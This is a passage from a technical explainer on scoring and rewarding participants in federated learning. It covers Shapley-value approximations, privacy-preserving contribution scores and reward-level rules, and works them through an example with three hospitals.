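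The server can also stop partway through an order. Once the coalition's value is close enough to the full group's, the server counts the remaining participants' contributions as zero and moves on to the next order. Ghorbani and Zou combined sampling with early stopping in Data Shapley (2019), which they designed to value individual examples in a pooled dataset.

Stopping early gives a slightly low score to whoever comes last. Suppose the server in the three-hospital example stops when fewer than 4 points remain. In the two orders where A and C arrive before B, the coalition has already reached 30 of the 33 points, so B gets zero instead of 3. B's average falls from 10.5 to 9.5. A clinic with data on a rare tumour could lose a larger share of its score, because it may add less than a point to overall accuracy in any order.

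### Rebuilding coalition models from stored updates

Sampling reduces the number of coalitions, but the server still has to train a model for each one. It can avoid that by reusing the updates from the group's ordinary training:

1. All participants train together as usual, and the server stores each update.
2. To estimate the model that a coalition would have produced, the server averages only its members' updates and applies the result to the shared model.
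3. The server tests the rebuilt model on its validation set.

Participants do no extra work. The server can rebuild each coalition's model across the whole of training and calculate one set of scores at the end. It can also calculate scores after every round and add them up, as Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. In their method, the value of coalition *S* in round *t*, written *v_t(S)*, is the change in performance when the server applies only that coalition's updates to the current shared model. A participant's total score is then

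*s_i* = Σ_t *φ_i(v_t)*

Each round's scores add up to that round's improvement, so the totals add up to the improvement over all of training. With ten participants and 100 rounds, calculating exact scores for every round takes about 102,400 tests but no retraining. *Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning* (2023) describes GTG-Shapley, a widely used later method that also rebuilds models from updates and combines this with sampled orders and early stopping.

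Rebuilt models can differ a lot from retrained ones. If B and C had trained without A, B's second update would have started from a model that had never been trained on A's data. The stored update instead starts from a model that A has already improved, so B's data improves it less. The rebuilt model for B and C therefore still depends on A's data. The method also needs models whose parameters the server can average, so Wei and colleagues could not apply it to their decision trees.

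### Owen sampling

Owen sampling draws random coalitions instead of random orders. The server picks a probability *q* between 0 and 1, includes each of the other participants with that probability, and measures how much participant *i* adds to the resulting coalition. Low values of *q* produce small coalitions and high values produce large ones. Averaging evenly over all values of *q* gives the Shapley value exactly:

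*φ_i* = ∫₀¹ E[ *v(S_q ∪ {i})* − *v(S_q)* ] d*q*

*S_q* is the random coalition and E denotes the average over many draws. In the three-hospital example, A adds 24 points if B is absent and 9 if B is present, so its average gain at a given *q* is 24 − 15*q*. The average of this gain over *q* from 0 to 1 is 16.5.

In practice the server uses only a few values of *q*, and the choice affects the scores. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues, 2025) uses two values, 0.5 and 1, in its main experiments. With only those two values, the formula would give A 12.75, B 6.75 and C 6. B's lead over C would shrink from 4.5 points to 0.75, because the calculation leaves out the small coalitions in which B is most useful.

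### How close the shortcuts come to exact scores

Wei and colleagues compared several shortcuts with exact scores from retrained models. The table shows their results for ten participants and a small neural network. They divided FEMNIST by writer and the census records by occupation. The error is the combined size of the mistakes divided by that of the exact scores, so a method that gave everyone a score of zero would have an error of 1.

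| Method | FEMNIST: minutes | FEMNIST: error | Census: minutes | Census: error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact, with retraining | 1,600 | 0 | 483 | 0 |
| Sampled orders with early stopping, with retraining | 51 | 0.82 | 12 | 2.19 |
| Rebuilt models, scored once at the end | 24 | 3.09 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Rebuilt models, scored every round | 63 | 0.83 | 93 | 3.83 |
| GTG-Shapley | 18 | 0.85 | 24 | 3.95 |
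| Small coalitions first (IPSS) | 9 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.08 |

Most of these methods did little better than giving every participant a score of zero, and some did far worse. The measure heavily penalizes scores that are all too high or too low by the same factor, though this doesn't affect schemes that use only the ranking. But an error of nearly 4 is hard to accept if rewards depend on the size of each score.

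IPSS, Wei and colleagues' own method, did much better. It retrains models, but only for the smallest coalitions. With ten participants and a limit of 32 coalitions, it evaluates the empty coalition, all ten single participants and 21 of the 45 pairs. This works when data is plentiful and a participant adds very little to a coalition that already has several members.

IPSS would be less accurate for a participant whose data stays useful however many others join. If a server applied the same idea to the three hospitals and left out only what each one adds when it joins the other two, A would score 13.5, B 9.5 and C 4. C would lose a third of its score and B only a tenth, although C has the distinctive data. A group with a rare-disease clinic should therefore test at least some large coalitions before relying on IPSS.

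*Rewarding the Heroes* reports much better results for GTG-Shapley. With 16 participants and CIFAR-10 photographs, its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking by exact scores, where 1 means identical rankings. GTG-Shapley took 12.4 seconds, while the exact scores took 18,500. However, the exact scores also came from models rebuilt by combining stored updates, so the test measured how well GTG-Shapley approximates a complete calculation with rebuilt models, but not the error from rebuilding models instead of retraining them.

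*Rewarding the Heroes* proposes a method that reached a correlation of 0.985 in half a second. It first sorts participants with similar updates into groups, with about √n groups for n participants. It then estimates each group's Shapley value from 50 sampled joining orders. Finally, it divides each group's score among its members according to how well their updates match the direction that would reduce validation loss. With chest X-rays divided among 100 simulated hospitals, this method took 14 seconds and had a correlation of 0.965 with the reference ranking. Sampling 10,000 joining orders took more than five hours and had a correlation of 0.990.

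The final division within groups uses an exponential formula, not a Shapley calculation. The formula can turn a moderate difference in match into a 148-fold difference in score. This helps pick out outstanding participants, but two hospitals in the same group could get very different scores for fairly similar contributions.

### FedOwen and Trajectory Shapley

Two recent methods calculate scores during training and use them to improve the shared model. FedOwen (KhademSohi and colleagues, August 2025) combines Owen sampling with early stopping. The server uses the scores to decide who trains in the next round and how much weight each update gets. One time in ten, it picks participants at random so those with low scores can still be chosen.

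The FedOwen experiment had 100 participants, with ten training in each of 100 rounds. All the scoring methods used the same number of tests per round and the same rules for choosing and weighting participants. FedOwen took about 0.2 seconds per round to calculate the scores. The table shows the shared model's final accuracy with the most uneven data.

| Dataset | Federated averaging | GTG-Shapley | Sampled orders | FedOwen |
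|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 77.60% | 79.22% | 84.08% | 84.77% |
| Medical images (MedMNIST) | 15.42% | 15.31% | 18.36% | 19.53% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 59.96% | 60.90% | 65.64% | 69.79% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 21.48% | 22.99% | 24.88% | 25.73% |
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 19.44% | 20.07% | 21.28% | 21.83% |

FedOwen beat simple sampling of joining orders in 28 of the 30 combinations of dataset and data split, but by less than one percentage point in 21 of those 28. KhademSohi and colleagues also compared it with three other scoring methods, which mostly did worse than simple sampling. They did not compare any method's scores with exact Shapley values, although they could have done so with ten participants per round. A better shared model suggests that the scores helped to choose useful participants, but it does not establish that each participant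 got the right score, as a reward scheme requires.

Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, change what the server measures in each round. The server trains a copy of the shared model on its own validation data and treats the resulting update, *Δ_val*, as a reference. A coalition's value depends on how close its average update, *Δ_S*, comes to that reference:

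*v(S)* = 1 / (1 + ‖*Δ_S* − *Δ_val*‖² / ‖*Δ_val*‖²)

A perfect match has a value of 1. An empty coalition leaves the model unchanged and has a value of 0.5, so a coalition with a value below 0.5 has moved the model away from the reference. The server estimates Shapley values from 20 sampled orders in each round, adds them up across rounds, and uses the totals as weights when it averages updates. Any participant with a negative total gets a weight of zero.

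The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 100 participants, of whom either 20 or 50 trained on deliberately wrong labels. Ten participants trained in each of 500 rounds, and the server had 500 validation images. Trajectory Shapley produced a more accurate shared model than federated averaging, leave-one-out scoring or CGSV, which scores participants on how well their updates agree with the group's. When 50 participants had wrong labels, federated averaging and CGSV made little progress, while leave-one-out scoring continued to improve the model and came second.

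The individual weights are less reassuring. Trajectory Shapley gave zero weight to all 20 bad participants in the first setting, but also to many honest participants with uneven data. Leave-one-out gave the bad participants small weights and most honest participants substantial ones. If these weights decided rewards, leave-one-out might treat honest participants more fairly, even though its shared model was less accurate. Kuznetsov and Wang do not compare their scores with exact Shapley values either.

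### Missed rounds

Per-round methods usually give a participant a score of zero for any round in which it does not train. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 60% in the first round and then climbs slowly to 90%. A hospital that is offline for the first round misses its share of that 50-point gain and may never make it up, even if its data is identical to that of a hospital that was present.

*Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) shows that when the server picks participants at random, two participants with the same data will probably get different scores. Wang and colleagues think scores should depend partly on timing, since an update can matter more at one stage of training than at another. Such dependence is reasonable if a hospital chose to join late, but not if the server left it out by chance. Groups of institutions can mostly avoid the problem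 by having everyone train in every round.

### When random error changes the ranking

Sampling can also break symmetry, because two participants with identical data can appear in different positions in the sampled orders. In the three-hospital example, the chance that two random orders both put A before B is one in four. B would then score 3, below C, which always scores 6. With ten random orders, the chance that B scores below C is about 1%.

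Zhou and colleagues measured such reversals with ten participants, each holding 100 hotel reviews, using information gain as the value function. Sampling random orders reversed about 15% of the pairs, and Owen sampling reversed about 11%. Errors in the scores averaged only 3% to 4%, but the true scores were close together because the participants had drawn their reviews at random from the same source. On a dataset of credit-card records, Owen sampling reversed slightly more pairs than sampling random orders did.

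Zhou and colleagues reduced reversals by spending more effort on the least certain scores. They define a participant's fidelity score as

*f_i* = (|*φ_i*| + *ξ*)² / Var(*φ̂_i*)

where *φ̂_i* is the estimated score, Var is its variance across repeated samples, and *ξ* is a small constant that allows for scores near zero. At each step, the server takes another sample for the participant with the lowest fidelity. It also learns which coalition sizes cause the most variation and samples them more often. With the same budget, this cut reversals on the hotel reviews to between 3% and 5% of pairs. The budget was 1,300 marginal contributions, though, and ten participants have only 1,024 coalitions, so an exact calculation would have been affordable too.

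Scores can also change with the rule used to combine updates, even when the participants and their data stay the same. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) compares per-round Shapley scores under eight such rules, in more than 20,000 training runs with three or five participants. In some three-participant cases, switching rules changed a participant's share by up to half of the total reward. When all participants had almost the same amount of data, equal scores were closer to their true shares of the data than the Shapley scores were under any of the eight rules.

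*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) tried to remove this instability by averaging. The server repeats the whole training process 30 times, picks one of five combining rules at random in each round, and averages the scores from all the runs. The scores varied at least four times less between runs than between eight fixed rules. In 85% of 324 test cases, the average was also closer to the participants' shares of the data than an average over the fixed rules was.

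Thirty training runs may be feasible for a few institutions with small models. But averaging removes only random error, and any bias the runs share remains. On CIFAR-10, with data split almost equally, the worst-scored participant's average score was still about 27 percentage points away from its share of the data. Data share is a doubtful standard for contribution, but three participants with similar data should not get such unequal scores.

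A server can estimate how uncertain its scores are by repeating the sampling, and preferably some of the training, with different random choices. If two hospitals swap ranks between repetitions, the group should treat them as tied. This matters most when a small difference in score could move a hospital to a lower reward level.

### When leave-one-out is enough

Leave-one-out needs one model from the full group and one with each participant left out. For ten participants that is 11 models, compared with 1,023 for exact Shapley values. It is enough when the group only wants to know whether losing a particular member would make the model worse, or to find participants whose updates harm the model, as in Kuznetsov and Wang's experiment.

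Leave-one-out scoring can also be enough for rewards if the participants' data does not overlap. The group can check this by adding up the scores. The three hospitals' leave-one-out scores add up to 18 of the 33 points, which leaves almost half of the gain uncredited. If the total were close to 33 and participants never added more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one, the leave-one-out scores would be close to the Shapley values.

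Under the same condition, called diminishing returns, a participant's Shapley value always lies between its leave-one-out score and the value of its standalone model. The group will probably need the standalone models anyway, to check that nobody does worse by joining. In the example, A's Shapley value must lie between 9 and 24, B's between 3 and 18, and C's must be exactly 6. The group therefore knows, without any sampling, that A ranks above C. B's rank is still unknown, so the group could use its remaining budget to find out how much B's data overlaps with A's.

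Leave-one-out becomes less reliable in large groups of similar participants. If removing a hospital changes accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on 1,000 validation scans, the hospital's score depends on three scans, and another training run might reverse the result. Leave-one-out also works poorly with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that each participant would then have to calculate and report its own score.

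## Scoring participants when their updates are kept private

Most scoring methods need the server to see each participant's update. Individual updates can reveal information about a participant's data, so secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates.

In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number for every parameter. One adds these numbers to its update and the other subtracts them. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds up all the updates. The server can still train the shared model, but it cannot tell which participants improved the model.

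### Which coalitions anyone can still test

Suppose hospitals A, B and C finish a round of training under secure aggregation. The server has the shared model from before the round, which stands for the empty coalition, and the model from after it, which stands for the full group. Hospital A has both models and its own update, so it can add that update to the old model to get a model for A alone, or subtract it from the new model to get one for B and C.

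| Who | Coalitions it can test |
|---|---|
| Server | Nobody; A, B and C together |
| Hospital A | The server's two, plus A alone; B and C |
| Hospital B | The server's two, plus B alone; A and C |
| Hospital C | The server's two, plus C alone; A and B |

The three hospitals can together test all eight coalitions. In larger groups, some coalitions go untested because *n* participants can test only 2*n* + 2 of them. Ten participants, for example, can test 22 out of 1,024. In a group of two, secure aggregation does not protect the participants from each other, since each can subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's.

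The server could ask for a second sum that leaves out A, but subtracting it from the first would reveal A's update. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to an earlier method that gives the server sums for selected subgroups, because each participant's update is then hidden among fewer others.

### Scores that participants report themselves

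Leave-one-out scoring is still possible, but only hospital A can calculate A's score. The server has to send A the validation set and trust the score it reports. In the three-hospital example from the previous section, A's score is 9, because the group gains 33 points with A and 24 without it. If A claims that B and C gain only 10 points without it, its score rises to 23, and nobody can check the claim without A's update.

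Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two replacements. The first, Fair-Private, averages what participant *i* adds to the rest of the group and what it adds to an untrained or earlier model on its own:

*α(i)* = ½ · { [*v(N)* − *v(N∖{i})*] + [*v({i})* − *v(∅)*] }

The server then rescales these averages so that they add up to *v(N)*. Fair-Private therefore satisfies the efficiency, symmetry and null-player axioms, but the rescaling makes it violate additivity.

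Fair-Private gives the three hospitals scores of 16.5, 10.5 and 6, which equal their Shapley values. The scores match whenever data overlaps only between pairs of participants, as it does between A and B. Overlaps among three or more participants cause errors because Fair-Private leaves out the coalitions of intermediate size.

Fair-Private still relies on each participant to report its own results. The second score, Everybody-Else, calculates *i*'s score from the other participants' reports. Each other participant *j* reports how much better the full group does than *j* alone, and how much the group achieves without *j*. Both figures include *i*'s contribution:

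*e(j)* = [*v(N)* − *v({j})*] + [*v(N∖{j})* − *v(∅)*]

Participant *i*'s score is the sum of the other participants' *e(j)*, divided by 2(*n* − 1)² and then rescaled so that all the scores add up to *v(N)*. For hospital A, B reports 15 + 30 and C reports 27 + 27. The total is 99, which divided by 8 gives 12.38 before rescaling.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley value | 16.5 | 10.5 | 6 |
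| Leave-one-out | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Fair-Private | 16.5 | 10.5 | 6 |
| Everybody-Else | 12.38 | 10.88 | 9.75 |

Everybody-Else ranks participants correctly but makes their scores much more equal. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer gives zero to a participant that adds nothing. In their three-participant example, such a participant gets 0.75 out of 3. They consider this a small sacrifice because a free-rider can disguise itself with random updates anyway.

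The problem gets worse in larger groups. When the *α* values already add up to *v(N)* and the empty coalition has a value of zero, the formula simplifies to

*EE(i)* = [ (*n* − 2) · *v(N)* + *α(i)* ] / (*n* − 1)²

With ten participants, one that contributes nothing gets 9.9% of the total score, and one that contributes everything gets 11.1%. Rewards proportional to these scores would be almost equal. A group can base rewards on the ranking instead, or widen the gaps between scores before setting rewards, but widening the gaps also magnifies errors.

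Participants can also manipulate Everybody-Else by misreporting. Hospital C's reports do not enter its own score directly, but they do enter the total used for rescaling. Suppose C reports that it gains 18 points alone, when it really gains 6, and that A and B gain 15 without it, when they really gain 27. Before rescaling, A's and B's scores fall while C's stays the same. After rescaling, C has 11.92, A has 11.46 and B has 9.63, so C moves from last place to first. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues recognise that participants can lower one another's scores in this way, and suggest screening for unusual reports or replacing the sum with a median.

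### How well these scores match Shapley values

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested both scores on skin photographs, brain scans, tissue slides and CIFAR-10. They divided each dataset unevenly among nine participants, calculated scores in the tenth round of training, and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of participants matched the ranking by Shapley values from retrained models, where 1 is a perfect match.

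| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skin photographs | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain scans | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tissue slides | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The two new scores rank participants almost identically, as the formulas predict when everyone reports honestly. Each participant has to test only two extra models, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of participants.

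Other tests compared the rankings with Shapley values from rebuilt models. On CIFAR-10, Fair-Private's correlation fell from 0.95 with six participants to 0.87 with fifteen, while leave-one-out's fell from 0.79 to 0.43. With nine participants, Fair-Private's correlation rose from 0.79 in the fifth round to 0.97 in the fifteenth.

These results are good evidence for ranking participants, but weaker evidence for setting the size of rewards. Before comparing score sizes, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from all the others and divided by the average, which removes most of the compression in Everybody-Else. They also assumed a balanced validation set that every participant could use.

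### Scoring encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Privacy-preserving gradient-based fair federated learning* (Adamek and Schulze Darup, 2024) uses it to score each participant by how closely its update agrees with the group's. All participants share one secret key, which the server does not have. Each participant also adds a separate layer of ordinary encryption to its messages to and from the server, so the others cannot intercept its update and decrypt it with the shared key.

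1. Each participant scales its update to a standard length, encrypts it and sends it to the server.
2. The server combines the encrypted updates into a group update. It then calculates encrypted dot products, which measure the length of each update and how far it points in the same direction as the group's.
3. The server arranges the participants in a ring and sends each one's dot products to its two neighbours. The neighbours decrypt these few numbers and each calculate the cosine similarity, which requires a division and a square root that would be very slow under encryption.
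4. The server checks that the two answers match and uses them to update the participant's running score.

The participant being scored plays no part in step 3, and a neighbour that lies will be caught unless the other neighbour tells the same lie. The server then uses the scores to decide how much of the encrypted group update each participant receives.

Encryption increased the calculation time per round from about 0.1 seconds to 50 seconds on a small computer, for a network with about 100,000 parameters. That would add nearly an hour and a half over 100 rounds, not counting communication. A larger server could do much of the work in parallel. Adamek and Schulze Darup simulated the encryption in most of their experiments, but a fully encrypted run on handwritten digits reached an average accuracy of 95%, close to the simulated 96%.

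The choice of score is a bigger problem than the delay. Scoring participants by their agreement with the group penalises those with rare data, and encryption doesn't correct this. When Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested a similar score in 2026, its rankings had average correlations of only 0.00 to 0.21 with Shapley rankings on their four datasets.

Encrypted scoring can use accuracy instead, but it takes much more computing time. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) calculates Shapley values for each round while keeping the models and the participants' test data private. One participant creates the encryption keys and shares them with the others but not the server. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the calculation took about 76 hours with one server, compared with roughly 17 minutes without encryption.

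Adding a second server reduced this to 11 hours. Each participant splits its test data into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server, so neither server can read the data alone. The servers then multiply encrypted models by unencrypted parts of the data, which is much faster than multiplying two encrypted numbers. The servers also skip examples that two smaller coalitions have already classified correctly, on the assumption that the combined coalition would too. This cut the time to about three hours, which may be acceptable if a group calculates scores only occasionally.

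### Adding noise and accepting a lower score

Encryption protects updates during the calculation, but anyone who receives the finished model can still query it and may learn about the training data. Differential privacy limits what they can learn by adding random noise, so that including or removing any one record has only a small effect on what others see. Smaller values of a setting called *ε* give a stronger privacy guarantee.

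Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, let each participant choose its own *ε*. The participant summarises its data in a set of totals that contain everything the model needs, adds noise to them, and sends them once. The variance of the noise is

*λΔ²* / (2*ε*)

where *Δ* is the most that one record could change the summary and *λ* is a setting that the group agrees on. Halving *ε* therefore doubles the variance.

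The value of a coalition is how far its noisy summaries move the model's beliefs about its parameters away from the starting beliefs:

*v(C)* = *D*_KL( *p(θ | o_C)* ‖ *p(θ)* )

Here *o_C* stands for the coalition's noisy summaries, *p(θ)* for the beliefs before seeing them, *p(θ | o_C)* for the beliefs afterwards, and *D*_KL for a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The average of this value over possible data and noise equals the information gain described earlier. More noise makes the beliefs change less, which lowers the participant's expected value, its Shapley score and the quality of the model it receives.

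For example, suppose a participant sends the total of ten measurements of one unknown quantity, with the same variances of 1 as in the earlier example. The information gain is 1.20 without privacy noise. Privacy noise with a variance of 10 reduces it to 0.90, and a variance of 90 reduces it to 0.35.

The server has to account for the noise when it updates the beliefs. When Sim and colleagues treated noisy summaries as exact, a participant that added a lot of noise could get the highest score because the noise changed the model so much.

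The experiments accounted for the noise and involved three participants, using artificial data, California house prices and diabetes records. One participant's *ε* was raised from 0.004 to 12.5 while the others stayed at 0.2. That participant went from the least valuable to the most valuable, although it never had the most data. Privacy also reduced the value of the combined data, by 26% on the diabetes records and 37% on the house prices when everyone used an *ε* of 1.

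This scheme works only for fairly simple Bayesian models and a single exchange of summaries. Neural networks need many updates, and each one reveals a little more, so keeping the same overall privacy guarantee requires more noise in every update. *Data value estimation on private gradients* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that testing more coalitions can then make scores worse. With *k* tests, the noise in each update has a variance proportional to *k*. The variance of its effect on the model's loss can be proportional to *k*², and averaging over the *k* tests reduces this only to *k*.

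They address this by having each participant send a running average of its current and earlier noisy updates. Averaging cancels some of the noise and reveals nothing more, because it reuses numbers that are already private. They tested how reliably low scores identified wrong labels in federated learning on handwritten digits, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Compared with no privacy, noise lowered the result by 0.20 without averaging and by 0.08 with it.

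### Fair price or penalty

Lowering the score of a participant that adds noise is reasonable, because the other participants receive less information from it. If noise didn't lower the score, cautious legal departments would probably ask for as much as possible, and the shared model would suffer. Sim and colleagues intend the lower reward to make participants choose the weakest privacy guarantee that meets their needs.

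This argument fails when a participant cannot choose how much noise to add. Suppose two hospitals have equally useful records, but stricter national law requires one to add more noise. That hospital gets a worse model for obeying the law, and the lower reward cannot change its behaviour. Its patients may then receive worse diagnoses. A hospital with more freedom can get a better model by weakening its patients' privacy, although the patients bear most of the risk.

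The same guarantee also hurts small participants more. In the example above, noise with a variance of 90 removes 71% of the information gain from ten measurements, but only 14% of the gain from 100. A small clinic is therefore at a disadvantage both because it has little data and because the noise hides a larger share of it.

Sim and colleagues suggest that the coordinator set a minimum level of privacy and make rewards more equal. A minimum stops participants from giving up too much of their patients' privacy, but it does not help a hospital whose legal duty is stricter than the minimum. The server could instead score everyone at the same noise level by adding noise to copies of the less noisy summaries until they match the strictest legal requirement. It would score those copies and train on the originals. The hospital under the strictest law would then not score lower because of its legal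 duty, but no participant would score higher by adding less noise than that law requires. Lowering scores for extra noise is easiest to defend when it applies only to noise beyond what the law requires.

Joining may also leave a participant worse off than working alone. The scheme only guarantees a model at least as valuable as one trained on the participant's own noisy summary, so a hospital that can legally use its exact records in-house might train a better model by itself.

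### What a score can reveal

Scores can leak information even when the updates stay hidden. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) warn in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that an unusually high score for a record can reveal that it was in the training data, that it is rare, or that it strongly influenced the model. A participant's total score covers many records, so it usually reveals less about any one of them. But if a clinic has only a few patients with a rare tumour, a sudden rise in its score for that tumour class could reveal that it has treated another such patient.

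One participant's score can also reveal something about another's data. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) describes an attack on scores for individual records, which works because adding a record changes the scores of similar ones. To find out whether a record is in the dataset, the attacker creates comparison datasets with and without it, calculates scores for each, and checks which scores are closer to the real ones. Similarly, a hospital whose score drops when a new participant joins can infer that the newcomer has similar data.

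Adding noise to finished scores is difficult because the noise must hide the largest effect that any one record could have, while most records have very small effects. Fu and colleagues reviewed eleven record-scoring methods, and only one, which scores each record using only its near neighbours, came with any formal limit on that effect. In the scheme by Sim and colleagues, participants add noise before scoring, so the privacy guarantee also covers the scores and the reward models.

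A group can reduce leakage by telling each participant only its own score, or only its reward level, and by updating scores less often. But if the scores add up to a known total, each participant can subtract its own score to find the sum of the others' scores, or the other's exact score if there are only two participants.

### What each method protects, and from whom

| Method | What it hides | From whom | What remains exposed |
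|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation with reported scores | Each participant's update | The server and, in groups of three or more, other participants | The reported test results and the shared model |
| Encrypted agreement scores | Each update and the shared model | The server; a second layer of encryption protects updates from other participants | The scores, and every update if the server colludes with any participant |
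| Encrypted accuracy scores | Each participant's model and test data | The server or servers, and other participants | The scores, and private data if parties collude |
| Noise added by each participant | Whether any one record is in the data | The server, other participants and later users of the model | General facts about the dataset, including its size and noise level |

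## Turning scores into reward levels

The Shapley values of hospitals A, B and C are 16.5, 10.5 and 6. They add up to 33, the shared model's gain in percentage points over an untrained model. If the server used these values directly as rewards, A would receive a model with a gain of 16.5 points, less than the 24 points it gets by training alone. B would get 10.5 points instead of 18, and C would get 6, the same as it gets alone.

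Shapley values divide a fixed total, here 33 points. The hospitals' standalone gains add up to 48, so no division of 33 could leave every hospital at least as well off as before. Under diminishing returns, a hospital rewarded with its raw score can never do better than it would alone. But the server can copy a model, so each hospital can receive any level up to 33. The group needs a rule that turns scores into levels on that scale.

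### Conditions for a set of rewards

Sim and colleagues set out in 2020 what such a rule should achieve. They write *r_i* for participant *i*'s reward level, and measure it with the same value function as the coalitions:

- Feasibility: no level is below zero or above *v(N)*, since the server cannot make a better model than all the data allows.
- Weak efficiency: at least one participant receives the best model.
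- Individual rationality: everyone's level is at least the value of their standalone model.
- Fairness: levels follow contributions, in the sense described below.
- Stability: no coalition could leave and give every one of its members a better model.
- Group welfare: the levels add up to as much as possible.

Sim and colleagues treat stability as optional. They also have to accept that a scheme may only partly achieve group welfare, because maximizing welfare means giving everyone the best model, which conflicts with fairness.

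Fairness has four conditions. The first two apply the null-player and symmetry axioms to reward levels. Under the third, a participant gets a better model than another if it adds at least as much to every coalition and more to at least one. Under the fourth, a participant that raises its own contribution while everything else stays the same gets a better model than before, unless it already had the best one.

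These last two requirements rule out some simple schemes. Suppose new records at hospital C make its data more useful to B but change nothing else. C's Shapley value would rise, but its standalone value and leave-one-out score would stay the same. A group that used either of those two as the reward level would therefore not reward C for the improvement.

Which rewards are stable also depends on whether participants receive money or models. Suppose two participants create all the value and a third adds nothing. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) shows that payments are stable only if the third gets nothing, because otherwise the first two could leave and keep the third's payment for themselves. Any move from Shapley shares towards equal shares therefore gives them a reason to leave. When the reward is a model, giving the third participant a copy takes nothing from the other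 two, so more equal rewards can only make a group of this kind more stable.

### Where proportional rewards fail

The obvious rule is to give the top scorer the best model and everyone else a model whose value is proportional to their score, so that a participant with half the top score gets half the value. Sim and colleagues use an example with two participants to show why this can go wrong. Participant 1's data is worth 7 alone, participant 2's is worth 5, and the combined data is worth 8.

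Participant 1 adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. Participant 2 adds 5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3. Participant 1 gets the best model, worth 8. Participant 2's Shapley value is three-fifths of participant 1's, so it gets a model worth three-fifths of 8, or 4.8. That is less than the 5 it has alone, so it would refuse to join.

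### The rule with an adjustable exponent

Sim and colleagues' solution is to shrink the gaps between participants:

*r_i* = (*φ_i* / *φ**)^*ρ* · *v(N)*

Here *φ_i* is participant *i*'s Shapley value, *φ** is the highest Shapley value in the group, *v(N)* is the value of the best model, and *ρ* (rho) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly rewards depend on scores. At *ρ* = 1, rewards are proportional to scores, so a participant with half the top score gets 50% of the best model's value. At *ρ* = 0.5 that participant gets 71%, and at *ρ* = 0.1, 93%. Participants keep their ranking as long as *ρ* is above zero, and the top scorer always gets the best model.

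To find which values of *ρ* satisfy individual rationality, start from the requirement that *i*'s reward is at least its standalone value *v_i*:

(*φ_i* / *φ**)^*ρ* · *v(N)* ≥ *v_i*

Dividing by *v(N)* and taking logarithms gives *ρ* · log(*φ_i* / *φ**) ≥ log(*v_i* / *v(N)*). The logarithm on the left is negative for anyone below the top score, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*ρ* ≤ log(*v_i* / *v(N)*) / log(*φ_i* / *φ**)

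The group needs a *ρ* that meets this limit for every participant, so *ρ* can be no larger than the smallest limit. Participant 2's limit in the example is log(5/8) / log(3/5), or about 0.92. At *ρ* = 0.9, participant 2 gets 5.05 and has only a small reason to join.

Stability appears harder to check because any coalition might leave. However, the rule gives higher scorers better models, so the member with the most to lose from leaving is always the coalition's top scorer. For each participant *i*, the group can therefore take the coalition *C_i* of everyone who scores no higher than *i* and check that *r_i* is at least *v(C_i)*. Any other coalition with *i* as its top scorer is part of *C_i* and cannot be worth more. Twenty checks are then enough for twenty participants. The limit on *ρ* has the same form as before, with *v(C_i)* in place of *v_i*:

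*ρ* ≤ log(*v(C_i)* / *v(N)*) / log(*φ_i* / *φ**)

Since *C_i* always includes *i*, this limit is never higher than the one for individual rationality, so a group that meets it satisfies both conditions.

### Reward levels for the three hospitals

The table applies the rule to scores of 16.5, 10.5 and 6. Each level is a gain in accuracy over an untrained model, in percentage points.

| *ρ* | A | B | C | Stable? |
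|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 33 | 21 | 12 | No |
| 0.7 | 33 | 24.0 | 16.3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 33 | 26.3 | 19.9 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 33 | 30.1 | 27.0 | Yes |
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | Yes |

Proportional rewards already satisfy individual rationality here, because 21 and 12 are above the standalone gains of 18 and 6. But B and C can train a model with a gain of 24 without A. If they left together and shared it, B would gain 3 points and C would gain 12. B is the higher scorer of the two, so the group is stable only if B gets at least 24:

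*ρ* ≤ log(24/33) / log(10.5/16.5) ≈ 0.705

At *ρ* = 0.7, B gets slightly more than 24 points and no longer gains by leaving. C would still gain, since it gets 16.3 points and could get up to 24 by leaving with B. Stability only requires that every possible breakaway group include at least one member with no reason to leave, so a stable group can still contain dissatisfied members.

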